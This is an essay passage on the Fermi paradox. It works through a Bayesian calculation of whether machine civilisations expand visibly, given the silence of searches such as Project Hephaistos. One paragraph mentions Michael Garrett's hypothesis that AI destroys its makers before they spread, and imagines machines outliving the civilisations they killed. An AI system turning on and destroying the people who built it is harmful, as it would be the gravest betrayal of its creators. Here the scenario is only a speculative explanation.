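The searches count against the view that machine civilisations are common and usually expand in ways we would notice. Kurzweil still held that they expand but gave up the idea that others are common, while Ćirković did the reverse. The observations alone cannot show who was right.

Suppose that p is the probability, before anyone searches, that a typical machine civilisation expands conspicuously, and q is the probability that such civilisations are common. If the two are independent and silence rules out only the combination, the probability of conspicuous expansion becomes:

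new p = p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

The table starts with p at 50%.

| Probability that others are common (q) | Probability of conspicuous expansion, given silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | just under 50% |

Silence is strong evidence against expansion for someone who was sure that other civilisations exist, but it should barely change the mind of someone who thinks we are alone. Someone who starts out 99% sure that civilisations expand, and undecided about whether others are common, will end up 98% sure of expansion and 99% sure that others are rare. This is roughly Kurzweil's position, though his confidence comes from the law of accelerating returns, not from astronomy. The calculation also assumes that we would see an expanding civilisation if one existed, which is doubtful if it travels at close to the speed of light.

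Even good evidence about other civilisations might not apply to ours. Our machines will stay at home if other civilisations did so because travel between stars is impossible, but they could choose differently if those civilisations stayed by choice.

A third possible reason, which some people fear, is that AI destroys civilisations before they can spread. Ivliev cites the astronomer Michael Garrett, who proposed this as an explanation of the Fermi paradox. This explanation works only if the AI also fails or does not expand, since machines that had killed their makers could still build Dyson spheres.

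None of the searches could show whether machines had replaced their makers on a single planet. A planet like the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of its star's light, while the Hephaistos candidates would need to capture at least 7%. Machines could run every planet around the five million stars in the sample, and use all the starlight reaching those planets, and Project Hephaistos would not detect them.
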